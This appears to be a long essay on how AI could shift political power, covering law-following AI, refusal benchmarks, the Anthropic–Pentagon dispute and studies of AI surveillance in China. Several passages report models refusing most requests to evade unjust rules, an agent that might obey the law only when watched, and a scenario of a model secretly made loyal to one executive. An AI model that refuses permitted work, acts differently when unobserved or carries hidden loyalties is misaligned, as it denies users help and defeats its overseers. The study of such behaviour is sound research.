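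The people who build the delegates could also affect the outcome. Suppose 49% of citizens support a bill, and a flaw in the underlying model makes 3% of the opponents' delegates vote for it by mistake. The bill then passes with about 50.5% of the vote. Mistakes by human voters partly cancel out, but delegates built on the same model could all err in the same direction.

Lavi acknowledges that the biggest obstacle is getting the scheme introduced. A country would have to elect leaders willing to build it and then give up their own power, but people who seek power usually want to keep it. Lavi calls the idea "speculative" and "paradoxical", but defends it as a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that if nobody develops the model, nobody will ever use it.

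*A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* suggests a less radical idea: AI could watch politicians and executives for corruption and deceit, and report serious problems without revealing everything else it had seen. Few leaders would let a human team follow them around all day, but they might accept software that kept most of what it learned private. The hope is to reach standards that no human oversight could, such as 99.99% reliability against bribery.

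A reader of the essay objected, much as Livermore does, that leaders' need for human officials may keep them accountable. The author replied that small bureaucracies often behave better than large ones, and that AI should assist existing institutions rather than replace them. That answer is reasonable if leaders want to be watched. A leader who doesn't want this could choose the monitoring software, limit its access or ignore its reports, so the scheme needs an auditor the leader can't dismiss.

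Hughes (2018), in *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, gives the fullest defence of algorithmic rule. He argues that a bureaucracy is already a kind of algorithm, because it applies written rules to cases, and that automation only removes the clerks and the paper. He says automation can also make the rules fairer, and cites a hiring algorithm that selected 26% more African American and Hispanic candidates than human recruiters did. He admits that algorithms can be biased towards elites, and that sentencing software has had less success because it learns from the records of a racist society.

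Hughes does not want AI to rule. He compares the idea of an AI that works out what people really want to a Communist Party that claims to know the workers' true interests. He argues that decisions about policy and money are political, so people have to debate them. But he concludes that public oversight must also be automated, because individual citizens are badly equipped to check an automated state. This condition is useful, but it can go unmet, since most citizens' groups, unlike ministries, have no budget for software.

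### AI that obeys the law

One obvious design is an AI that will not break the law for anyone. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents that can do computer work as well as human experts. Such an agent would be loyal to the person or agency it worked for but would refuse illegal orders, especially where the stakes are high, as they are in government. For example, it would refuse a minister's order to search the tax files of opposition donors without legal grounds.

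Lawyers used to assume that programmers would have to translate each law into code, which works for a speed limit but hardly for a ban on "unreasonable" searches. Language models can read laws as people do, so O'Keefe and colleagues think developers could train agents to follow large parts of existing law, above all constitutional and criminal law. They would place legal duties on the agents themselves. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) describes the central innovation as the idea that an agent could have duties without the full rights of a legal person.

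Hernandez Delgado questions whether this is technically possible, because an agent might obey the law during testing and stop when no one is watching. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before giving the agents any public power.

A harder problem is that rulers can change the law. A law-following agent would protect citizens from a president who ignored the legislature, but not from a legislature that voted to ban protests, unless a constitution forbade the ban and courts enforced it. A law-following agent would have enforced segregation on Montgomery's buses until the Supreme Court ruled against it, or until the agent concluded that the Court would do so.

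AI companies have published rules that ask more of their models than obeying the law. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's rule that its models should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI's that its models should not erode participation in civic life. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models compares a model that refuses to help with such a concentration of power to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and applies the rule to requests from Anthropic itself. Under a rule about legitimacy, a model can refuse to help enforce a repressive law as well as refuse an illegal order. But the model, or the company that trains it, must then judge which uses of power are legitimate.

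### What models do when people ask

Martorell and colleagues tested how often models refuse to help with shifts of power. They wrote 576 requests in English and put them to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese. In some requests the user wanted to gain power without anyone else losing any, in others to reduce someone else's power, and in the rest to take someone else's power for themselves. None of the requests specified a method, so a model couldn't refuse because the method was violent or illegal.

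On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone's power and 23.6% of power grabs. For power grabs, refusals rose from 13.8% when the target was one person to 41.3% when it was a whole society. This behaviour was roughly in line with the published rules, but the models still gave some help with nearly six in ten attempts to take power from a society.

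That result isn't as bad as it sounds, because the requests covered settings from academic life to fiction, and much of what counts as taking power is legitimate, such as winning a licence that a competitor now holds. Average refusal rates varied from about 1% to 35% between models, so a government could get very different results from different suppliers. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for all three kinds of power shift. This could matter in an automated ministry, where most instructions might come from other software.

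Citizens may also want an AI system's help against a bad rule. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied this with 1,290 invented cases in which a user asks how to get around a rule. They required the request to be for evasion because a model could otherwise have helped by drafting a complaint. In most cases the rule had an obvious defect. For instance, the authority had no right to impose it or applied it retroactively, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. A control group of cases involved fair rules. They dropped any case in which a reasonable person might have defended a supposedly unjust rule.

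The researchers put the cases to 18 model versions from seven families and used another model to classify the answers. Two human reviewers checked a sample and agreed closely with its judgements of whether the answers helped. The models refused or deflected 75.4% of the requests about defective rules. They helped with the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of the requests about fair rules, so they did take some account of whether a rule deserved obedience.

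Some refusals had another explanation, because more than half the cases about defective rules required knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to get past a security system. In the remaining cases, the models still declined 59.6% of the time. They helped most often when the rules came from illegitimate authorities, but even then with only about a third of requests.

The models' responses discussed whether the rule deserved compliance in 57.5% of the cases about defective rules, and more than half of the refusals included such a discussion. Making models more willing to help would not fix this by itself. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the requests about defective rules but also with 33.5% of those about fair ones. It was 1.7 times as likely to help against a defective rule as against a fair one, compared with nearly six times for the average model.

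The two studies together don't show that models help the powerful and refuse the oppressed. Martorell and colleagues counted partial help as help, while Pattison and colleagues counted sympathy and general advice as a failure to help, and the studies used different models and requests. Martorell and colleagues also found no clear sign, for any single type of request, that models treated users who already had power differently from newcomers.

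Other tests focus on repression itself. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses 96 requests, adapted from Andrew Hall's Dictatorship Eval, on subjects such as military coups, press censorship, surveillance and ethnic persecution. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and Neudert (2026) tested 17 models on material drawn from more than 2,100 real cases of authoritarian states trying to influence opinion abroad. Most of the models would assist such operations at least some of the time. Some toned down the false claims while complying, and others invented details that made the claims more harmful.

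A request to a chatbot does not closely simulate an order inside a ministry. The ministry's system might have the relevant files, a record of earlier instructions and a plausible explanation of why the order is lawful. A model that refuses to tell a stranger how to silence a newspaper might still comply when a government department asks it to review a list of broadcasting licences.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

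In 2026 Anthropic's limits on the use of its Claude models led to a legal fight with the US government. The American military already used Claude in classified systems, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper article based on reports by Reuters and Al Jazeera. The Department of Defense wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reported that Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the company refused defence secretary Pete Hegseth's request to remove the restrictions.

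On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so defence contractors could also lose the right to use its products in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged the decisions in separate courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for the company (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

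On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the reasoning. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and held that the law did not require hostile intent on Anthropic's part. The dissenting judge thought it did.

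The department has since stopped using Anthropic's products. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

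Both sides have a serious argument. An elected government is accountable for military decisions in a way that a company isn't, and commanders need to know in advance what their equipment will do. But permitting "all lawful uses" lets the government decide how far its own surveillance may go, at least until a court or the legislature intervenes. A model that followed the law would have met the Pentagon's stated demand. The disagreement was about what protection citizens should have where the law provides none.

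The case supports the view that design and ownership matter, since a supplier's restrictions were an obstacle to a powerful department. But Anthropic estimates that its refusal cost it billions of dollars in business, and a smaller company might have given way in February. The appeals court's reasoning could make such refusals rarer, because it allows the government to treat a model's ability to refuse as a defect in the product.

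### What the law forbids governments to build

Legislators can also set limits that apply to every supplier. The European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. Governments and companies may not score people over time on their behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to bad treatment out of proportion to what they did. The Act also forbids systems that use only someone's personality or profile to predict whether they will commit a crime, and systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras.

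Police may use live facial recognition in public places only to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects in certain listed serious crimes. They also need a national law that allows it and approval from a court or independent authority, although in an emergency they can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. The rules for searching recorded footage afterwards are looser.

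These exceptions are narrowly written, but a government needs the same cameras and software to use them as it would to follow everybody. Under the social scoring ban, a benefits office can still use relevant data to rate claimants' risk of fraud. The Act doesn't cover systems that states use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled a dispute like Anthropic's.

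### Who can remove the rule

For every safeguard of this kind, somebody has the power to remove it. The easiest way is to give the model different instructions. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, tested 17 models for authoritarian attitudes, such as submission to authority and aggression towards people who break with convention. Adding a simple instruction to be authoritarian to the text an operator gives a model before users speak to it made 15 of the 17 more authoritarian. Without the instruction, the models showed far fewer such attitudes in realistic tasks than in questionnaires, which suggests that the operator's wishes may matter more than the models' usual leanings.

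If instructing a model doesn't work, a government can retrain one that its developer has released for anyone to download, or buy from a company with fewer objections. A legislature can repeal a ban. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes on the way to seizing power.

If this objection is right and the people in power can remove any rule, the design of the systems matters less than it seemed, and who governs matters more. The objection also restores part of the case that the outcome does not depend on who holds power, because when a careful government builds a powerful system with good rules, its successor may keep the system and remove the rules.

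Forethought replies that there are some safeguards no leader can remove alone. For example, a company might run the model on its own computers and enforce its terms technically, or the legislature might supervise how the government uses the model. Even an imperfect safeguard can deny leaders a clear opportunity to seize power, and without such an opportunity they may never consider it. These safeguards work best when different people control the model, the contract and the law, and at least one of them is willing to lose money or office by refusing.

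Removing a rule also requires engineers to retrain the model, and any of them could object, resign or tell a journalist. That protection depends on the AI company needing human engineers. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive replaces them with obedient AI systems, then orders that the next model be made secretly loyal to him.

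## The view that AI delivers less control than it promises

A ruler who overcomes the courts, engineers and suppliers still needs the software to work. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that it will not work well for the most ambitious purpose, finding future opponents in a whole population. Such a system scores how risky each person seems, and somebody has to decide what score should trigger police action. A low threshold catches more opponents, but also many people who have done nothing. These people and their families become angry, and everyone else learns that obedience won't keep them safe. Raising the threshold spares more innocent people but misses more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and they don't think better software can remove it.

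### Looking for a thousand people in ten million

The dilemma is severe because active opponents are rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are organising against the government, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would wrongly flag 99,990 people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 101,000 names given to the police would belong to organisers. A stricter setting might wrongly flag only 0.01% of other people but catch 60% of the organisers.

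| Setting | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Organisers as a share of the list | Organisers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 990 | 99,990 | 1% | 10 |
| Strict | 600 | 1,000 | 37.5% | 400 |

The police could work with the strict list, but the 400 organisers they missed may well be the most careful ones.

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, but that is true only if the detector's accuracy stays the same. A detector that caught 99% of the organisers and wrongly flagged 0.001% of other people would produce a list of 990 organisers and about 100 others. The ruler would still face a trade-off, but a much easier one. The argument therefore depends on whether any system could become that accurate, and so on whether organisers behave differently from other people in ways that appear in the data.

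Much repression doesn't require this kind of prediction. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at recognising people the police already suspect, at least in controlled settings, and at filtering messages with predictable wording. A government that already has its opponents' names and photographs can arrest them without having to predict who they are.

### A ruler who doesn't mind mistakes

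The dilemma also assumes that the ruler has some reason to avoid punishing innocent people. In the example, moving from the strict setting to the loose one catches 390 more organisers and flags 98,990 more innocent people, or about 254 for each extra organiser. A ruler will choose the loose setting unless scruples or fear of public anger make punishing 254 innocent people seem worse than leaving one organiser free.

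Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, model a dictator who has no scruples at all. He loses power if his enemies make up more than a share θ of the population. Their actual share is α, and the secret police label each person correctly, as an enemy or not, with probability ρ. To survive, he must kill or imprison this share of the population:

m = (α − θ) / (q − θ), where q = ρα / (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α))

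Here q is the proportion of people labelled as enemies by the police who really are enemies. Suppose that 20% of the population are enemies and the dictator can survive 10%. With perfect information, he removes about 11% of the population, all of them enemies. If the police label 90% of people correctly, he removes 17% of the population, including 5% who are innocent. If they label 70% correctly, he removes 37%, including 24% who are innocent. So a dictator with poor information punishes more people, knowing that many of them are innocent.

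In this model, better information also makes repression easier, and so more attractive relative to holding free elections. Accurate AI could reduce the number of innocent people a dictator punishes while giving more rulers a reason to become dictators.

Gregory and colleagues compare the model with records from Stalin's secret police. An order of July 1937 set limits of 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison sentences, and invited regional offices to ask for more. By the campaign's end in November 1938, almost 387,000 people had died under it. An earlier campaign against richer peasants did provoke the anger that Anastasopoulos and Lian expect. The secret police counted 13,754 mass demonstrations in 1930, with about 2.5 million participants. Stalin's forces crushed the resistance, and he ruled until his death in 1953.

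A flawed detector can also deter people. Starting to organise raises a person's risk of being flagged from 1% to 99% at the loose setting, and from 0.01% to 60% at the strict one. That increase frightens potential organisers, and it is large even when nearly everyone flagged is innocent. It shrinks only if organisers learn to look like everyone else. If the loose detector caught 5% of organisers instead of 99%, organising would add only four percentage points to a person's risk.

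China's response to the covid pandemic provides evidence for both sides. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code that could determine whether they could travel or even leave home. Some people wrongly got a red code and had no workable way to appeal. In November 2022 anger at the restrictions led to protests in several cities, and in December the government abruptly dropped most of the rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle of tightening and loosening "threshold whiplash".

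But the restrictions were also damaging the economy, so the protests may not have been decisive. The police later detained some of the protesters. In the most notorious use of the codes, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red deliberately, to stop them from travelling to a protest. Broad repression also may not always cause anger. PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff* summarises a paper in which Zirui Yang proposes that Chinese citizens come to see censorship as normal once it extends well beyond political threats.

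### Checking everyone on the list

A government could also narrow down the list of 101,000 names by investigating each person. If each investigation took an officer a day, 450 officers could finish in about a year, which a determined police state could manage. AI might finish in hours by reading everyone's messages and payment records. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a "dramatic reduction in the cost and labor" of large-scale surveillance.

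A second check that was as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes would leave about 980 organisers and 1,000 other people on the list. A third such check would leave about 970 organisers and 10 others, which would almost remove the dilemma.

In practice, the checks would tend to make the same mistakes. The treasurer of a hiking club messages dozens of people, collects money and books coaches, so each check may flag her as a political organiser. If a tenth of the wrongly flagged people have records like hers and the second check always gets them wrong, about 10,900 innocent people would remain on the list with the 980 organisers, who would make up only 8% of it. Running the same data through a third system wouldn't clear the treasurer. The police would need new information, perhaps from somebody who had been on the hikes.

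Law (2026) reports in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship* that AI systems scan posts and flag suspicious ones for Chinese censors, but people still make the final decision in ambiguous cases. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, says it is unclear whether AI has made public security much cheaper. He cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent about 1,332 billion yuan on public security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion. That figure predates today's language models. It is also weak evidence of the cost of each check, because a state that can check people cheaply may check more of them.

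### What frightened people hide

Rulers want to silence their opponents and to know what people think, but silencing people makes it harder to learn their views. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI could make this old problem worse. Suppose 30% of citizens are angry with the government and one in ten of them says so online, so the government's software counts 3% of citizens as angry. After a crackdown, 40% are angry but only one in forty of them dares to say so. The software now counts 1%, and the ruler wrongly concludes that anger has fallen.

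Officials also distort the data. Farrell and colleagues describe how some Chinese officials moved poor villagers into city apartments to improve the poverty statistics, and the villagers later became poor again. Software can then perpetuate such distortions. For example, police might make 60 arrests in one district and 40 in another that is equally discontented, because they patrolled the first more heavily. If the software assigns next year's patrols in the same proportion, the arrests will probably come out at 60 and 40 again, and nothing in the records will show that the districts are alike. A newspaper or a lawsuit might expose the mistake in a democracy, but an autocracy has fewer ways of discovering it.

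The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, explains that Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. Yang found that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises. Training it on more censored posts hardly helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors didn't control, improved it significantly. According to Law, such foreign data cannot fully replace what is missing, because people inside China use different coded language.

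Censorship filters work best on words that censors have already identified. In September 2025 microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A user of the messaging app WeChat then sent a colleague a joke about immortality, and it never arrived. Protesters in November 2022 got round such filters by holding up blank sheets of paper. But once censors understand a new symbol, the software can search for that too, so such tricks may work only briefly.

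The two replies to the threshold problem are weaker when people hide what they think. Punishing everyone on the list gives people more reason to hide their views, which makes the next list less accurate. Cheap follow-up checks don't help much if they rely on the same guarded messages. A government could rely more on records that are harder to fake, such as payments and movements, but these show what people do rather than what they would do if the police looked weak.

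However, a ruler may not need to know what people think. A reader commenting on Farrell's post pointed out that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without especially reliable information about public opinion. The reader attributed this to the Party's cohesive leadership and close ties with the army, and thought that local officials and informants would probably keep it well enough informed. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* similarly describes a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local police stations and party officials behind China's digital systems. These people can tell the government what its software misses, but the government then depends on people who can lie or refuse to cooperate.

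### Plans that leave too much out

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott studied governments that made society "legible", or simple enough to understand from the capital. They standardised names, measures and land records, and some went on to redesign farms and villages to match their plans. In one of his examples, German forestry officials replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree because the timber was easier to count and sell. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did badly because the plan had left out much of what kept the soil healthy.

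Anastasopoulos and Lian see AI surveillance as a modern version of this mistake. A risk score reduces a person to a number, and people then change their behaviour to improve the number. AI has an advantage over Scott's planners because it can use thousands of details about each person and read ordinary language instead of boxes on a form. Follow-up checks could add more detail. But officials have to choose the examples that teach the system what counts as disloyalty, and if they are wrong, more detail will only help the system copy their judgement.

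Scott's book is better evidence that such states govern badly than that they lack control. He argues that Soviet collective farms were less efficient than their planners had promised, but made it much easier for the state to dictate what peasants grew and to take their grain. A ruler who cared only about taking the grain could ignore the inefficiency.

### Servants that nobody can punish

In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025), the legal theorist Scott Veitch argues that AI will eventually leave authoritarian states less secure. Such states rely on punishment and loyalty, and neither works on software. An AI agent that breaks the law can't be imprisoned, and it can copy itself or move abroad. It can also imitate devotion to the party without feeling any. And if AI takes over people's work, the state will have more unemployed and resentful citizens to manage.

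Veitch's first points apply to highly independent AI agents, and barely to a network of cameras. They also understate what a government can do. It can retrain or switch off a program that runs on government computers, even if it can't frighten it, and software can obey without feeling loyal. But if a government does lose control of its agents, cheap follow-up checks could make things worse, because it would be relying more on systems it could no longer trust.

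Veitch's point about unemployment conflicts with the rentier argument, in which people whose work nobody needs lose the power to strike. They might still riot, but a ruler who didn't care about them might find riots easier to suppress than strikes. Veitch supports his forecast with legal and political theory, and theory alone doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

### Seeking control and achieving it

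A government can do great harm in seeking control even if it fails to achieve it. After the protests that began in 2022, Iran installed AI cameras to identify women who broke the law on covering their hair. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that many women kept defying the law, and that in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The cameras had failed to keep people off the streets, so the government used live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

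Surveillance can also work for a time because people overestimate it. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Citizens who believe the software detects everything will censor themselves, which leaves the government less censoring to do. They may stop once they have seen the software make obvious mistakes. The argument doesn't show how often this happens, or whether the fear wears off in months or decades. Answering those questions would take field studies of surveillance and unrest.

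The difference between seeking and achieving control also limits how far this view counts against the others. If Anastasopoulos and Lian are right, AI adds less to a government's abilities than the capacity reading of holder-independence implies, but a government may still keep seeking more control. A ruler whose system fails may abandon it, or may conclude that it needs more cameras and a lower threshold.

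AI that fails to give a ruler control can make him more dangerous. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a paper from the University of Chicago, models a dictator whose repression makes losing power worse for him. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, gets worse advice and makes bigger mistakes. If he also relied on software that wrongly showed his people to be content, he would have one more reason to ignore anyone who warned him.

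## What AI already used by governments shows

Some disagreements between these views can be checked against what governments have already done, including whether AI reduces unrest and whether governments of every kind use it for control. People run all the governments discussed below, and most of their systems only recognise faces or match records, so the evidence can't directly show how a state run by AI would behave.

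### Police purchases and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared Chinese police purchases with local protests to find out whether AI reduces unrest. The data on unrest covered 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database that extracts events from news reports. The data on purchases came from nearly three million government contracts, which included 28,023 purchases by the police and other security bodies from firms that make facial recognition software. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

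The police buy more of this software, and more cameras, after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area smaller than a province and larger than a county) rises by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, software purchases rise by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. These purchases barely rise before the unrest, which suggests that the police are reacting to it. A year after buying the software, the police hire fewer people, and more of the new recruits work at desks.

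These reactions make it hard to tell whether the software works. If the police buy the most facial recognition where people protest most, a simple comparison could make the software look like a cause of protest. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used 18 weather measurements to predict unrest in each prefecture. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder help to predict whether a prefecture will have unrest too. They then tested whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police already had more facial recognition.

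The study found that police AI software reduced unrest when the weather made unrest more likely, but made almost no difference in average weather. When the weather was one standard deviation more favourable to unrest, unrest rose by about 0.92 standard deviations in prefectures with an average amount of the software. It rose by only about 0.69 in those with one standard deviation more software, a quarter less. A similar rise in software and cameras together removed about half of the increase. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest.

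AI bought by bodies outside the security services, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect on unrest. This suggests that the effect of AI bought by the security services isn't simply due to better government in the places that buy AI. The researchers also found that past unrest, police hiring and the career incentives of local leaders didn't explain it.

Unlike the weather, police purchases are under officials' control, so a city that buys facial recognition may also recruit informers or receive stricter orders from Beijing. The study can't rule out every difference of this kind. Its main estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The data come from news reports, so a protest that the police prevented looks the same as one that reporters missed, although Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of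 local unrest.

The study measures unrest from one quarter to the next, not whether a government survives. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. But their result counts against the strongest version of the view that AI disappoints rulers, because the software seems to have helped the police when unrest was most likely.

### Arrests and hospital beds

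Protests may decline because people are frightened, because the police arrest the organisers or because the government deals with the complaints. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) looked at how arrests and public services changed under the Golden Shield Project. The project gave police in China databases of the population, internet monitoring and tools for tracking identity cards, and later added street cameras. The government introduced it in stages, so Xu could compare counties that had the new systems with counties that didn't yet.

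Counties that completed the first phase spent about 4% to 12% more on public security than they otherwise would have. In the camera phase, pilot counties each arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year, against an average of 0.13, so political arrests nearly doubled. Across the roughly 660 pilot counties, that is about 60 extra arrests a year. The true number is probably higher, because the figures come from a database of known political prisoners.

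Xu also found that spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties with surveillance. The number of hospital beds was 2.4% lower than it would have been without the cameras. In Xu's theory, a ruler who can't tell committed opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied has to keep everyone reasonably content, for example with public services. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Obedient citizens could therefore be worse off even if they never attract police attention. Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that are not rentier states, so it doesn't apply to the welfare states of the Gulf monarchies.

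One objection is that surveillance may lead the police to treat more people as radicals without helping them find real opponents. Xu replies that most of the prisoners arrested for online activity had used the internet to mobilise people against the government. This is some evidence that the police can find organisers despite the threshold problem, but it doesn't show how many they missed.

By 2017 the difference in arrests between pilot counties and other counties had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, which would mean that surveillance had worked, or that citizens may have learned to hide, which would mean that it had stopped working. Xu can't tell from his data which explanation is right.

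### Cameras, software and neighbourhood agents

Newer research separates tools that earlier studies often grouped together. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, used image recognition to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view pictures of China and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. In the most heavily monitored places, cameras reduced protest within about 200 metres and may have pushed some of it to streets 200 to 400 metres away. They had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests.

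Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. The paper's explanation is that people avoid cameras they can see, whereas facial recognition lets the police identify organisers and intervene before a protest grows. This agrees with the finding in *AI-tocracy* that cameras alone did little. However, the city-level result is an association, so other differences between the cities could account for part of it.

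The Chinese state also relies on human agents to watch neighbourhoods. According to Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes*, these agents lose between two and five points on their performance record if they fail to settle complaints and prevent collective action. They know residents' worries and can offer reassurance or promise to help. Both human and digital surveillance reduced protests, but adding agents also made complaints less likely to escalate into unrest, while adding cameras did not. A government that replaced its agents with cameras could therefore lose one way of calming people.

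Surveillance may also lose its effect over time. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) combines fieldwork in China with two national surveys that happened to coincide with surveillance pilots. New surveillance made citizens considerably more compliant at first, but the effect faded as they got used to it and reassessed the risk of disobeying. Strengthening the surveillance did not bring back the initial increase. This supports the idea that a government can bluff its citizens with surveillance only for a limited time, at least in everyday matters.

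Xu's later research is less encouraging for protesters. Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), which announced a talk by Xu, describes experiments and a national survey in which digital surveillance deterred people from taking part in politics. The announcement adds that this surveillance can spread quickly without much resistance because people hardly notice it. Both findings could be true if people break minor rules again once nothing happens to them but still avoid politics, where the penalties are heavier.

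None of these studies found that surveillance led to more protest. Earlier research on Guatemala, which Xu cites, suggests that police could destroy an opposition group by repeatedly disrupting its organisers' secret work, but that repressing protests already under way provoked escalation. If the same is true elsewhere, AI will help a government most when it identifies a protest early.

China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a Chinese police academy's patent for a system that would use sound sensors, cameras and official reports to flag protests, strikes and riots as they begin. If the system missed one, it would use the recordings to get better at this task, which police officers had chosen for it. The patent shows what the police want, but not whether the system works.

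### Which governments buy surveillance AI

Democracies have been using AI surveillance for years. Steven Feldstein's index for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) found it in 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) updated the index and counted 97 countries with such tools, 52 of them democracies.

These figures show where the technology is, but give little information about how governments use it. The index counts facial recognition, data-driven policing, automated monitoring of social media and "smart city" sensor networks, which may only manage traffic. Advanced democracies also tend to be rich enough to buy new technology. Because the index relies on public sources, it may miss more purchases in secretive countries.

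*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,636 international AI deals between 2008 and 2021. The table shows the average number of deals per importing country among the world's 100 largest economies.

| Supplier | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

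Strong democracies made more than twice as many surveillance AI deals as the other countries, but they also import more advanced technology in general. Allowing for this and for differences in wealth, weak democracies and autocracies were slightly more likely to import surveillance AI. Most of that difference was in Chinese exports. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a strong democracy, relative to its other advanced technology exports. American exports showed no clear bias either way.

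Weak democracies and autocracies bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, but strong democracies did not. In the less democratic countries, the purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of elections and other institutions. This doesn't prove that the technology caused the decline, since a ruler already dismantling elections may buy it as part of the same effort.

Chinese police purchases may have helped to create this export trade. *AI-tocracy* reports that firms that won a security contract after local unrest produced about 49% more software products over the next two years and became three times as likely to start exporting. A government seeking control can therefore make the technology cheaper or better for other governments.

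How a government uses the technology it buys seems to depend on its institutions. *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, from Stanford's CDDRL, summarises a study by Erin Carter and Brett Carter of nearly 20 years of contracts with the Chinese company Huawei. They found that Huawei technology made digital repression easier in autocracies but not in democracies. In democracies, courts and privacy laws more often stopped attempts at repression, and when those safeguards failed, journalists, campaigners and protesters could step in. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, an earlier study of Africa, similarly found that the technology helped autocracies shut down the internet and repress particular opponents.

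Holding elections may not be enough to stop governments from using surveillance against their critics. The South China Morning Post reports on research by the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) into smart-city surveillance in 11 African countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt. Governments had presented the systems as public safety measures but often used them against opponents and peaceful critics where legal oversight was weak.

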